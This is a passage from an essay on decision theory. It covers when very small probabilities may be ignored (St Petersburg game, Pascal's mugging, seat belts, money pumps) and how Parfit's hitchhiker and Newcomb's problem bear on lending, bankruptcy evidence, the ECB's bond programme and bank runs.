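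Choosing between two investments of the same size fits the condition well, since the owner gives up the same spending today for either one. Deciding how much to invest doesn't fit it, because every dollar she saves is one she can't spend before the end, so that decision has to take the survival probability into account. The forum writer seems to have seen the difference, and reported both planting avocado trees, which take about ten years to fruit, and playing a lot of video games.

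Card players have a similar habit. A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be, because nothing she does matters otherwise. But she could also resign and go home. If winning is worth $100 to her and an early night is worth $1, she should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1%, which she will never do if she considers only the case where the ace comes.

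Making several favourable assumptions in a row is also risky. A planner who assumes that five independent events, each with even odds, will all go her way is planning for an outcome with a one in 32 chance. Her plan may be excellent for that outcome and useless for the other 31.

Planning only for the case where the world survives is also a mistake if the choice affects whether it survives. One commenter objected that Alice would spend Bob's million on preventing the explosion. Another doubted that a million dollars could do much about a global danger by tomorrow. If the money could do much, P(R|π) would differ between her options, and she could no longer ignore the worlds in which everyone dies.

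This matters most to people who work on preventing a catastrophe. Suppose one of them thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years, with an 80% risk of killing everyone, or in twenty years, with a 10% risk. If everyone survives, there is an 82% chance that AGI came late, so she should choose her retirement investments mostly with the late scenario in mind.

Her work is different because effort usually changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%. If q is the risk, q(1 − q) roughly measures how much she can change it. This is 0.16 for the early scenario and 0.09 for the late one, so about 64% of the good she can do is in the early scenario, where she is much less likely to survive.

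## Seat belts and the proposal to ignore very small probabilities

Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians and philosophers have proposed that a small enough probability should count as zero. A borrower who turns down the forgiveness clause because an accident is too unlikely to think about is reasoning in a similar way. An agent who accepts the proposal picks a threshold, treats anything less likely as impossible, and maximises expected utility over what remains. If the probability of R is below the threshold, the agent ignores the direct effect of a policy for R, however much is at stake there.

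The proposal addresses a real problem, since maximizing expected utility sometimes requires choices that almost nobody would make. The proposal's defenders usually argue from two examples.

### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of the Daniel Bernoulli who calculated when Caius should insure his ship, described the first example in 1713. In the modern version, a casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The first outcome has a probability of one half, so it adds $1 to the expected payout. The second has a probability of one quarter and also adds $1, as does every later outcome. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the expected payout is infinite, and someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. Yet three players in four win $4 or less, and a player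 who paid $50 would have about a 3% chance of making a profit.

Daniel's logarithmic rule deals with this version, because it implies that someone with $1 million should pay only about $21 to play. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the casino could make the expected utility infinite again by changing the prize to something that does not lose value as it accumulates, possibly days of life.

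Nicolaus instead wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If we ignore probabilities below one in 10,000, only the first thirteen outcomes count, because the chance of needing thirteen flips is one in 8,192 and the chance of needing fourteen is one in 16,384. Each of the thirteen adds about $1, so the game is worth about $13.

### Pascal's mugging

In the second example, a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to give his victim a thousand quadrillion happy days. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that he is telling the truth. The offer is then worth 1,000 happy days on average, which is more than she could buy with the $10 in her pocket. If she thinks the chance is even smaller, he can promise more days.

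The philosopher Peter Baumann has replied that she should believe the stranger less the more he promises, so that the probability of his keeping the promise falls faster than the reward grows. Larger promises would then not persuade her, but her doubts would have to grow as fast as the numbers he names, and he can name larger ones without effort.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure gain. Expected utility theory is fanatical whenever utility has no upper limit. If the victim ignores probabilities below a threshold, she keeps her $10 whatever the stranger promises, provided she thinks the chance that he is honest is below that threshold.

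### The case for a threshold

One common argument for maximising expected value is that it gives good results over many repetitions. A bank with 100,000 loans can expect its losses to be close to the average. But the mugger's victim gets only one offer, and if she accepts it she will almost certainly lose her money.

Repetition may not help her anyway. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a toss of a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next toss. A single head would create an astronomical number of happy planets, but the chance of ever getting one is almost inconceivably small. Satan can always make the prize large enough for expected utility to favour accepting. But accepting almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture, so refusing is the policy that almost always works out best.

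Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws a similar lesson from the casino and the mugger. He argues that maximising expected utility can make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death, so he would treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker view that a rational agent may ignore them but does not have to. He argues that every rule for a practical activity needs a tolerance. A carpenter who cuts a board a millimetre too long has still followed the plan, and likewise an agent who ignores a one-in-a-quadrillion chance has still decided rationally.

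A related defence is that nobody can tell a one-in-a-quadrillion chance from a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance, even though the value of the mugger's offer changes tenfold between them. This defence applies better to the mugger's offer than to the casino, where the player knows the odds exactly.

Kosonen reports three proposals for where to put the threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | Value of the St Petersburg game |
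|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | about $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | about $17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | what he would pay to play the game | about $50 |

None of these three thresholds would let the borrower ignore her one-in-1,000 chance of an accident, though an error rate of one in a trillion trillion is below all of them. Buffon's figure also shows a problem with any threshold. A 56-year-old man can reasonably go about his day without worrying that he will die before it ends. But if he faces the same risk every day, he has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year, and he would be unwise to ignore that when making plans.

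### One trip and a lifetime of driving

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that acting on a very small probability is not fanatical, since people wear seat belts to guard against a risk of death of about one in a million per 500 miles. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay written in reply, objects that a fanatic would sacrifice almost anything, while wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, and that the one-in-a-million figure depends on the choice of 500 miles. The risk over a single mile is far smaller, so a driver who considers each mile separately could go the whole distance without a belt.

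Suppose a driver makes 1,000 ten-mile trips a year for sixty years. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill use, her risk of death without a belt is one in 50 million per trip and about one in 800 over her lifetime. (The essay puts the lifetime odds of dying in a crash at about one in 100, but at this rate she would have to drive five million miles to face that risk.) Suppose also that a belt would prevent half of these deaths, that she values her life at $10 million, and that she would pay 2 cents to avoid the trouble of fastening the belt.

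By expected value, wearing the belt is worth 10 cents a trip and costs 2 cents in trouble. Over her lifetime, it is worth $6,000 and costs $1,200. The lifetime totals are just the sums of the trips, so the belt is worth wearing on either calculation. If she ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, the verdict depends on whether she considers one trip or her lifetime. The risk on a single trip counts as zero, so the belt isn't worth the 2 cents of trouble, but the lifetime risk is above the threshold, so the belt is well worth wearing.

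The essay answers that the threshold should apply to the policy. The driver adds up the risk over all her trips, sees that it is large enough to matter, and commits to wearing a belt every time. One commenter thought she could reach the same conclusion without a principle that requires adding up trips. If she talks herself out of wearing the belt today with an argument that isn't specific to today, the same argument will work tomorrow, so her decision now affects many later ones.

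This answer works well for a young driver but less well as she gets older. When she has fewer than 5,000 trips left, the remaining risk falls below one in 10,000. If she considers only the risk still ahead of her, she should stop wearing the belt about five years before she stops driving. She will keep wearing it only if she sticks to the policy she chose at the start. For a passenger who rides in a car once in her life, the total risk never reaches the threshold, so under this rule she should leave the belt off while the commuter in the next seat should wear hers, although both face the same crash and the belts protect them equally well.

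The driver also has to decide which choices to group together. Falling off a ladder could kill her just as a crash could, so perhaps she should add up every risk of death she takes. As she combines more risks, she ignores fewer of them, because their total is more likely to exceed the threshold. The essay accepts that if she added up everything before applying the threshold, she would never ignore anything and would be maximising expected value.

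The same thing happens with loans. Suppose a borrower will take out fifty loans in her life, each with a 0.1% chance of an accident in which she loses a limb, and that she ignores any probability below 0.5%. If she considers each loan separately, she will never pay for a forgiveness clause. But the chance of at least one accident across all fifty is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, nearly ten times her threshold. If she judges her borrowing as a whole, the risk exceeds her threshold as long as she expects to take out at least six loans.

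Small risks can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air, which gives the crowd a few seconds of excitement. Each of the 15,000 people there has a one-in-20,000 chance of being hit. Under Buffon's threshold, each could ignore that risk and be glad of the excitement, even though there is a 75% chance that the bullet hits someone.

In another case, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many operators each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores her own chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators could avoid this by considering their combined chance of success. But then whether one operator should fire depends on how many others there are, even if she has no influence over them and her own chance of success stays the same.

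### How finely to divide the possibilities

Even for a single choice, the agent must decide how precisely to describe the outcomes, because their probabilities depend on the description. If the borrower's loan runs for a year, an accident on any particular day has a probability of only about one in 365,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. She could also divide the accident-free outcomes, for example by the weather on the day she repays, until every outcome is below the threshold and she has nothing left to compare.

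Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an example in which this problem is hard to avoid. Someone will receive extra happy life, with the length chosen at random between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so a simple rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold would ignore all of them.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count, but merging prizes of very different sizes brings the fanaticism back. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a bet gives a one-in-1.5-million chance of ten million units of utility and an equal chance of one unit. Each prize alone is too unlikely to count. Merged, they become a chance of about 1.3 in a million of winning five million units on average, which is above the threshold, so the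 bet looks better than one unit for certain. The essay therefore merges only prizes of similar size. It acknowledges that this fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last, but suggests that probably no theory gives a sensible value for that lottery.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a neater repair called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties. Dividing the accident by date no longer matters, because all the outcomes in which the borrower loses her leg are together at the bad end, and their total probability is still 0.1%.

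### Paying to keep a ticket

Another objection to tail discounting is that it can expose people to money pumps, where they make a series of choices, each reasonable by their own standards, that leaves them worse off for certain. Kosonen thinks this may be one of the hardest problems for every version of the threshold. Her example with two lottery tickets is aimed at the related view that people should ignore whatever they know won't happen, but it also works against a simple threshold.

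Suppose a woman ignores any probability below one in 10,000. She owns a ticket that pays $1,000 if she gets at least five of seven numbers right, which has a probability of one in 1,000, and she values it at about $1. She places no value on another ticket that pays $1 million if she gets all seven right, because the probability of that is one in 20,000.

The lottery company tells her that if she gets five numbers right, it will offer to swap her ticket for the million-dollar one. She knows she would accept, because the million-dollar ticket would then have a one-in-20 chance of winning, and she would give up $1,000 for that. Before the draw, however, she values her own ticket at $1 and the million-dollar ticket at nothing, so she pays the company 50 cents to withdraw the offer. She could have kept her ticket for free by declining the swap, so paying leaves her 50 cents poorer whatever the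 result. Someone who maximised expected value would have valued the million-dollar ticket at $50 from the start and welcomed the offer.

The trouble comes from breaking a rule called independence. If one prospect is better than another, a one-in-1,000 chance of the first should be better than a one-in-1,000 chance of the second, all else equal. But with a threshold, the better prospect can be ignored because the one-in-1,000 stage makes its probability too small.

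She could save the 50 cents by deciding now to refuse the swap and sticking to that decision. But if five of her numbers come up, she will have to turn down a ticket worth $50,000 on average and take $1,000 instead, because of a probability that no longer applies.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who rejects the threshold also faces an unwelcome consequence. They imagine a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

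If she accepts every trade, she is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for roughly what others call fanatical. If she would refuse some trade no matter how many years the devil added, she is timid. She can avoid both only by denying that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

A threshold makes her timid, because at the threshold no number of extra years can make up for even the smallest further drop in probability. But she starts refusing trades surprisingly late. If she uses Buffon's threshold and sets no upper limit on the value of extra years, she will accept the first 9,205 trades, which leave her with a chance of just over one in 10,000 of surviving the night. With Monton's threshold she would accept more than 35,000.

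*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests gradually reducing the weight given to probabilities to zero as they fall toward the threshold. This makes the last trades less attractive. But any probability above the threshold still has some weight, so if the value of extra years has no limit, the devil can compensate by offering enough of them.

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. The woman would then refuse further trades once the value of the years on offer was close to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate their argument against every kind of timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid theory implies that no increase in the number of lives could justify lowering that chance to 9.9%. Now change the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time. This is surely an improvement. Repeat the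 change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change looked like an improvement, yet the theory implies that the final raffle is no better than the first.

Recklessness has unwelcome consequences too. The St Petersburg game, played for utility, is better than any prize it can give. A player would therefore trade whatever she had just won for a new game, even though the new game is no better than the one she just played. A reckless agent would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain. Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that any of the options is comfortable, and someone who finds the threshold's consequences absurd should compare them with these.

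Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks the threshold excludes the wrong possibilities. He compares the mugger with a warlord who, in exchange for Kaczmarek's pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, he would pay the warlord and refuse the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits his view of how the world works, whereas magic that saves people in another dimension does not. He proposes that an agent may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could happen only if some picture of the world she scarcely believes were true. By this test, a car crash or a borrower's accident would have to be taken into account however rare it was.

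### Commitments that differ only below the threshold

Suppose a hospital manager is choosing between two backup generators at the same price. They perform differently only in a type of power failure that has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening while the hospital owns the generator. In that failure, the first generator would keep the intensive care unit running and the second would not. A manager who applies Buffon's threshold is indifferent between them, even though the first is better in every state where they differ, because the threshold ignores those states.

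A defender can add a tie-breaker, so that the manager considers probabilities below the threshold when two options are otherwise equal. That resolves this case, though Kosonen notes that more complicated cases still lead to choices that are worse in some states and better in none. The tie-breaker also no longer applies if the first generator costs one cent more, and the manager then buys the second.

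In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) raises the related problem that an agent who gives a state a probability of zero will refuse any bet on it. The manager would not spend a cent on a contract that pays $1 million if the power fails in this way. She would also sell such a contract for a cent, since she expects never to have to pay out.

Followers of CDT and EDT would at least take the failure seriously once it happened. A follower of UDT who used a threshold might not, because the failure was too unlikely to count under her original probabilities. Without the tie-breaker, she would have no reason to save the patients even while standing in the dark ward.

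The threshold does not remove indirect effects. A manager who ignores the chance of a failure still has a good reason to buy the better generator if patients who hear about it choose her hospital for their operations. But patients with the same threshold would not care which generator she bought, so she gains only if patients take into account a risk that she ignores.

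## A lender who lends only to people who would repay

A hospital can profit from a generator it never needs if patients choose the hospital because it has one. Lenders usually study their customers more closely than patients study hospitals, because lenders get their money back only if the borrower later repays it. They may refuse to lend to someone they expect to default.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

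Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a rescue that works like a loan. A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He promises her a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. And he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than keeping the money, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

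Let R be the situation in which he is at home and owes the reward. Under his present policy he almost never gets there, so p is close to zero, and so is the direct effect of changing the policy, p(a′ − a). If he were someone who would pay, the stranger would drive him home, and p′ would be close to 1. Almost all of his gain therefore comes from (p′ − p)(a′ − b′), where a′ − b′ is how much better it is for him to be home and pay the reward than to spend the night in the desert.

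Parfit argues that the traveller can't decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. The traveller knows that paying will be against his interest when the time comes and that he never acts against his interest, so he can't form the intention the stranger is looking for.

In later versions of the story, he will die if she leaves. Suppose he values his life at $1 million, the reward is $1,000, and the stranger judges a traveller correctly with probability q. A traveller who would pay gets home with probability q, while one who would not pay gets home with probability 1 − q and keeps his $1,000. Paying is the better policy if q × $999,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1 million, which happens when q is above about 50.03%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

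Once he is home, a follower of CDT keeps the money, since nothing he does now can put him back in the desert. A follower of EDT keeps it too. In Newcomb's problem he would take one box because doing so is evidence that the closed box contains the larger prize, but here he already knows he is safe, so paying would only make him poorer. A follower of UDT pays because paying was part of the best policy before the rescue, and a follower of FDT pays because the stranger's forecast depended on the same decision procedure he is using now.

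### A loan as two boxes

*Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life*, a 2026 blog post, argues that lenders play Omega's role every day. A lender can sue a borrower who defaults, pass her debt to a collection agency or damage her credit score, but sometimes it has to write the loan off. According to the post, a lender's main protection is to predict who will default and turn those people down.

In the post's example, a lender offers $1,000 now in exchange for $1,200 in a year, but refuses anyone it expects to default. The post turns this into Newcomb's problem by charging the player $1,200 to enter and putting $1,200 in the first box, both payable next year. The second box holds $1,000 today if the lender has predicted that the player will take only that box. Taking only the second box corresponds to repaying the loan, and taking both corresponds to defaulting.

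| Borrower's policy | Lender's forecast | Result with the boxes | Result with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | Repay | gets $1,000 now, pays $1,200 next year | gets $1,000 now, pays $1,200 next year |
| Repay | Default | gets nothing, pays $1,200 next year | gets nothing, pays nothing |
| Default | Repay | gets $1,000 now, pays nothing | gets $1,000 now, pays nothing |
| Default | Default | gets nothing, pays nothing | gets nothing, pays nothing |

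The match fails in the second row, which the post does not discuss. An honest player loses her entry price if the lender misjudges her, but an honest applicant owes the bank nothing if it turns her down. The boxes therefore make repaying look riskier than it is.

Another difference is that the participant in Newcomb's problem chooses before she knows whether the opaque box is full, whereas a borrower decides whether to repay after she has had the money for a year, so she knows what the lender predicted. She is in the position of Parfit's traveller after reaching home, and if defaulting has no consequences for her, she will default whether she follows EDT or CDT.

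### How accurate the lender must be

The post's author points out that the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem are so unequal that taking one box has the higher average payoff even if the predictor is barely better than chance, but admits to feeling differently when the second box holds only $1,001. That intuition is sound, since the predictor would then have to be right more than 99.95% of the time for taking one box to pay more on average.

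An ordinary loan is somewhere between these cases. Let v be what $1,000 today is worth to the borrower in next year's dollars. Let q be the probability that the lender forecasts her conduct correctly, and let d be the cost to her of any penalty for default. If her policy is to repay, she gets the loan with probability q and gains v − $1,200 from it. If her policy is to default, she gets the loan with probability 1 − q and gains v − d. Repaying is the better policy if

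q(v − 1,200) > (1 − q)(v − d),

or equivalently, as long as the penalty is not extreme, if q is greater than (v − d)/(2v − 1,200 − d).

Suppose v is $1,500 and there is no penalty. Repaying is then better only if q is above 5/6 (about 83%). (With the boxes, where a misjudged repayer loses $1,200, q would have to be above 90%.) A lender who is right 90% of the time gives a repayer an average gain of $270 and a defaulter $150. A lender who is right 51% of the time gives a repayer $153 and a defaulter $735, so being a defaulter is better with that lender.

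The traveller could rely on a much worse judge of character because his rescue was worth a thousand times its price. If a borrower needed cash so badly that v was $5,000, the lender would have to be right only 57% of the time. If v was $1,250, so that the loan barely benefited her, it would have to be right 96% of the time.

Penalties for defaulting reduce the required accuracy. With v at $1,500 again, a penalty worth $600 reduces it to 75%, and one worth $900 reduces it to 67%. A penalty worth $1,200 reduces it to 50%, and the borrower then no longer gains by defaulting, even once she has the money.

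A single q assumes that lenders recognise future repayers and future defaulters equally well, but they may not. The better policy for a borrower depends on how much more often lenders approve future repayers. With no penalty and v at $1,500, she gains $300 from a loan if she repays and $1,500 if she defaults, so repaying is better only if it makes her more than five times as likely to get the loan. If the lender approves 95% of future repayers and 30% of future defaulters, she is just over three times as likely to get it, and repaying is better only if the penalty for defaulting is more than $550.

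The lender also needs a minimum accuracy to break even. Suppose it makes $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $1,000 on each default. If it is right 5/6 of the time and has 600 applicants, half of whom would repay, it approves 250 repayers and 50 defaulters. It makes $50,000 on the repayers and loses $50,000 on the defaulters. If it is right only 51% of the time, about 83% of applicants must be people who would repay for it to break even. A lender that forecasts badly can therefore stay in business only where most people repay for some other reason.

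### Repaying except in hardship

Most borrowers have a third policy, which is to repay unless something terrible happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this happening during the year, and competition forces the lender to just break even. If the lender would charge someone certain to repay $1,200, it has to charge this borrower $1,200/0.99, or $1,212.12. She pays the extra $12.12 in the 99 years out of 100 when nothing goes wrong. An exception broad enough to cover one year in ten would raise the price to $1,333.33.

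The arithmetic is the same as for the forgiveness clause in Loan B, but this contract has no such clause. The borrower owes the money whatever happens, and the lender adds $12.12 because it doesn't believe she would repay in the bad year. A borrower who would sell her furniture to repay in that year deserves the lower price, but she gets it only if the lender can tell that she would. Otherwise, she helps pay for an exception she would never use, as a rich borrower would if the law made everyone take Loan B.

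The price can even correct for a borrower who ignores the bad year. Manski and Brock (2008), in *Competitive Lending with Partial Knowledge of Loan Repayment*, consider a borrower whose investment either succeeds or leaves her with nothing. If bankruptcy law protects her, she will have nothing after a failure however much she borrowed, so she decides how much to borrow as if success were certain. Without that protection, a failure would leave her in debt, and she would borrow less at the same price.

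Manski and Brock show that a borrower who values every dollar equally borrows the same amount whether she is unprotected and must repay r for each dollar, or protected and must repay r/p, where p is the chance of success. If r is $1.20 and p is 99%, r/p is about $1.212, which is also what the lender needs to charge the protected borrower to break even. The protected borrower gives failure no weight, but she borrows as much as if she had weighed it properly, because the lender's higher charge accounts for it.

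### A model in which nobody can default

If a lender's forecasts make credit expensive for people who might default, a law that stopped them from defaulting could make borrowers better off. Athreya, Tam and Young (2009), in *Are Harsh Penalties for Default Really Better?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, tested this idea in a model of households' working lives and retirement. Households' incomes tend to rise until late middle age but are also subject to random shocks, some of which last for years. Households can save, take out unsecured one-period loans, or default and face a penalty.

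Competing lenders in the model know everything relevant about each household. For a promise of one dollar next period, they pay one dollar times the probability that the borrower will survive and repay, discounted at the safe interest rate plus a 3% cost of lending. If there is no penalty for default, nobody repays, so nobody can borrow.

Athreya and his co-authors fitted the model roughly to American data, then made the penalty for default so severe that no household defaulted, and so none suffered the penalty. They measured the change in lifetime welfare for someone just starting out as an equivalent percentage increase in spending throughout life. College graduates gained 1.21%, people who had only finished high school 0.54%, and people who had not finished high school 0.52%.

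The gains came from cheaper and more plentiful credit. Young people could borrow against their future salaries at close to the safe rate, which helped graduates most because their incomes rose most steeply. The option to default was poor insurance because bad income shocks tend to last. When a household's income fell, lenders worried that it might default if things got worse, so they cut its credit just when it wanted to borrow.

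When the model allowed default, about 4% of households wanted to keep it, and when it did not, about 3% wanted to introduce it. Most of these were middle-aged people who had already done their borrowing and then had bad luck. Ex post, with few working years left, they valued debt forgiveness more than cheap credit. Almost none of the people starting out wanted default to be allowed.

Athreya and colleagues found gains under most of the assumptions they tried, but some were tiny. When they made households more tolerant of uneven spending over time and refitted the model, graduates gained 0.28% and the others 0.05% or less. Lenient penalties were better only for graduates who were certain to get the worst possible income every year, and only slightly. The model also fits the data loosely. Graduates with unsecured debts owed about 73% of a year's income in the data but only 15% in the model.

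A more serious limitation for the present question is that the model's hardships are all falls in income, not sudden large expenses such as those from illness or divorce. Athreya and colleagues acknowledge that lenient penalties were beneficial in earlier models that included such expenses, and they conclude that these catastrophes may be needed to justify American bankruptcy law. The accident in the loan example is such a catastrophe, so the model's result gives the poor borrower no reason to turn down Loan B.

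They also tried having the government cover part of lenders' losses, which weakens the link between a borrower's policy and the price she pays. Covering half the losses on eligible loans made people who were just starting out about 0.11% worse off, mainly because of the taxes needed to pay for it. When they assumed that the government covered every loss and never had to raise the money, lenders had no reason to care who would repay, and every household borrowed without limit and defaulted in every period.

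### Rates that fell before the law changed

The American bankruptcy reform of 2005 gives some evidence that real lenders act on forecasts of this kind. President Bush signed it in April, but it applied only to people who filed on or after 17 October. In the last week under the old rules, more than 400,000 households filed for bankruptcy, about thirteen times the usual number. A lender that set its rates by recent defaults would have raised them that autumn.

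Gross and colleagues compared credit scores using about 380,000 card offers that lenders mailed to American households between 2004 and 2007. Before April 2005, interest rates had moved similarly across credit scores. Right after the law was signed, months before the new rules applied, rates began to fall for the scores where bankruptcies would later drop most. A customer who opened a card that summer was unlikely to have the debt cancelled under the old rules, and lenders seem to have set their rates accordingly.

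For people with low credit scores, the yearly risk of bankruptcy fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points. Gross and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rates lenders offered these borrowers by 1.26 to 1.58 points, and narrowed the gap between their rates and everyone else's by 12 to 15%. The smaller estimate uses data only through the end of 2006, so the approaching financial crisis is less likely to explain the result. Gross and colleagues also calculate that perfectly competitive lenders would have cut rates by 0.80 to 1.13 points for each point the risk fell, compared with the actual 0.7 to 0.9.

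Lenders also seem to have widened credit a little. For each one-point fall in the risk of bankruptcy, a household's chance of getting a card offer in a given month rose by 3 to 6 points. Gross and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because of how the survey collected the offers. The forecasts were right about the direction of change. Among borrowers with low scores, the share of new cards that went badly overdue or into default fell from 15.4% to 12.3%.

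The reform worked by making default more costly, so these results show lenders forecasting how groups of people will respond to a penalty. They don't show that a lender can tell which of two people with the same credit score would repay without a penalty.

### Repayment without a new decision theory

A defender of CDT can say that penalties and reputation are enough to explain why people repay. A follower of CDT who owes $1,200 repays if defaulting would cost her more than that in court fees, seized wages and lost opportunities. If she expects to borrow every year and gains $300 from each loan, losing access to more than four future loans would be enough to make her repay. The blog post suggests that people who take both boxes have a problem if their view implies defaulting on loans, but CDT doesn't imply defaulting when the penalties are this large.

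Reputation may matter less than this suggests. Athreya and colleagues point out that competing lenders can't punish default, because a lender who treated a past defaulter worse than her current risk justified would lose her to a rival. A default can make her future loans more expensive by revealing that she was a worse risk than lenders had thought. In the model, lenders already know her risk, so a default doesn't have this effect. Penalties therefore have to come mostly from the law.

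Legal and financial penalties may also be too small to explain how many people repay. Gross and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate by the economist Michelle White that 15% of American households could have benefited from filing for bankruptcy, when just over 1% filed. The usual explanation is that filing also takes effort and causes shame. A follower of CDT can include shame in d, since it is a real consequence of defaulting. But if d includes every kind of reluctance to default, the theory fits any repayment, including one by a person who simply thinks she should do what she would have promised.

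How much the theories disagree depends on the lender's accuracy. The table again assumes that v is $1,500, that the borrower already has the money, and that the lender's forecast depended on her actual policy.

| Lender's accuracy | Followers of CDT and EDT repay if the penalty is above | Followers of UDT and FDT repay if the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $1,200 | $1,188 |
| 70% | $1,200 | $800 |
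| 80% | $1,200 | $300 |
| 90% | $1,200 | they repay without any penalty |

When the lender predicts barely better than chance, the two groups behave differently only if the penalty falls within a $12 range. A follower of UDT also doesn't always repay. If the lender is right 70% of the time and the penalty is $500, the best policy before applying was to default, so she defaults. A policy of repaying except in hardship can also be the best one available if the lender has charged for the exception, so bankruptcy need not be the difficulty for people who take one box that the post suggests.

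CDT can also recommend that borrowers become trustworthy before they apply. Parfit discusses a theory of self-interest on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. If being trustworthy would get the traveller home, the theory requires him to become trustworthy, perhaps by building up the habit. On this theory, the payment itself is still irrational when he makes it. Parfit denies that the theory therefore fails by its own standard, since the traveller ends up in the desert because of a disposition that it required him to lose. He compares the traveller to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, and whose death is not the doctor's fault.

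That answer works for a traveller who had time to change, but someone who never thought about promises before his car broke down may not have had the chance. If he follows CDT and the stranger reads faces well, he stays in the desert, because neither a court nor concern for his reputation would make him pay. A defender of CDT can say that he made no mistake and was unlucky to meet someone who rewards a disposition to act irrationally. A follower of UDT in the same position needs no preparation, because she judges the payment by the policy it belongs to and can sincerely say she will pay.

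Few lenders are like the stranger. A bank that looks only at credit scores decides based on the borrower's past behavior and on what people with similar records went on to do. Suppose a borrower has a good score, is taking out the last loan of her life, and will face no penalty if she defaults. Whether she plans to repay doesn't affect whether she gets the loan, unless so many borrowers reason as she does that their defaults have already changed what a good score means. Apart from that case, a follower of UDT who cared only about money would default on this loan, though she would have paid the stranger.

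## Promises and threats that succeed by never being carried out

A traveller who would pay the stranger ends up at home owing her the reward, so his policy for R leads him into R. Other policies prevent R, because people who know what the agent would do in R take care that it never happens, so the agent never has to carry them out.

A promise of this kind calmed European bond markets in 2012. Investors feared the euro might break up and were charging Italy and Spain far more to borrow than Germany. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that, within its mandate, the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB announced the details of Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme under which it would buy the government bonds of euro countries in difficulty.

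The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) requires a country to accept a rescue programme from the euro area's bailout funds, with strict conditions on its economic policy, before the ECB will buy its bonds. The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on how much it would buy. By 2026 it had bought nothing under this scheme, as Wolswijk notes in *Prohibition of monetary financing* (2026).

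### How an unused guarantee stops a bank run

Diamond and Dybvig (1983) explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* how a guarantee can work without costing anything. In their model, a bank's depositors can withdraw at any time, although its investments take years to pay off.

Suppose 100 people deposit $1,000 each. The bank puts the money into projects that double it after two years but return just the original sum if the bank stops them after one. Each depositor has a 25% chance of needing her money after a year, and nobody else can check whether she does. Investing on her own, she would get $1,000 if she needed the money early and $2,000 if she didn't. The bank offers $1,200 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides what is left among the others after two.

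If only the 25 people who need their money withdraw early, the bank pays them $30,000. The remaining $70,000 doubles, and the other 75 depositors get about $1,867 each. The average payout is $50 lower than without the bank, but a cautious depositor will accept that in exchange for an extra $200 when she needs money early.

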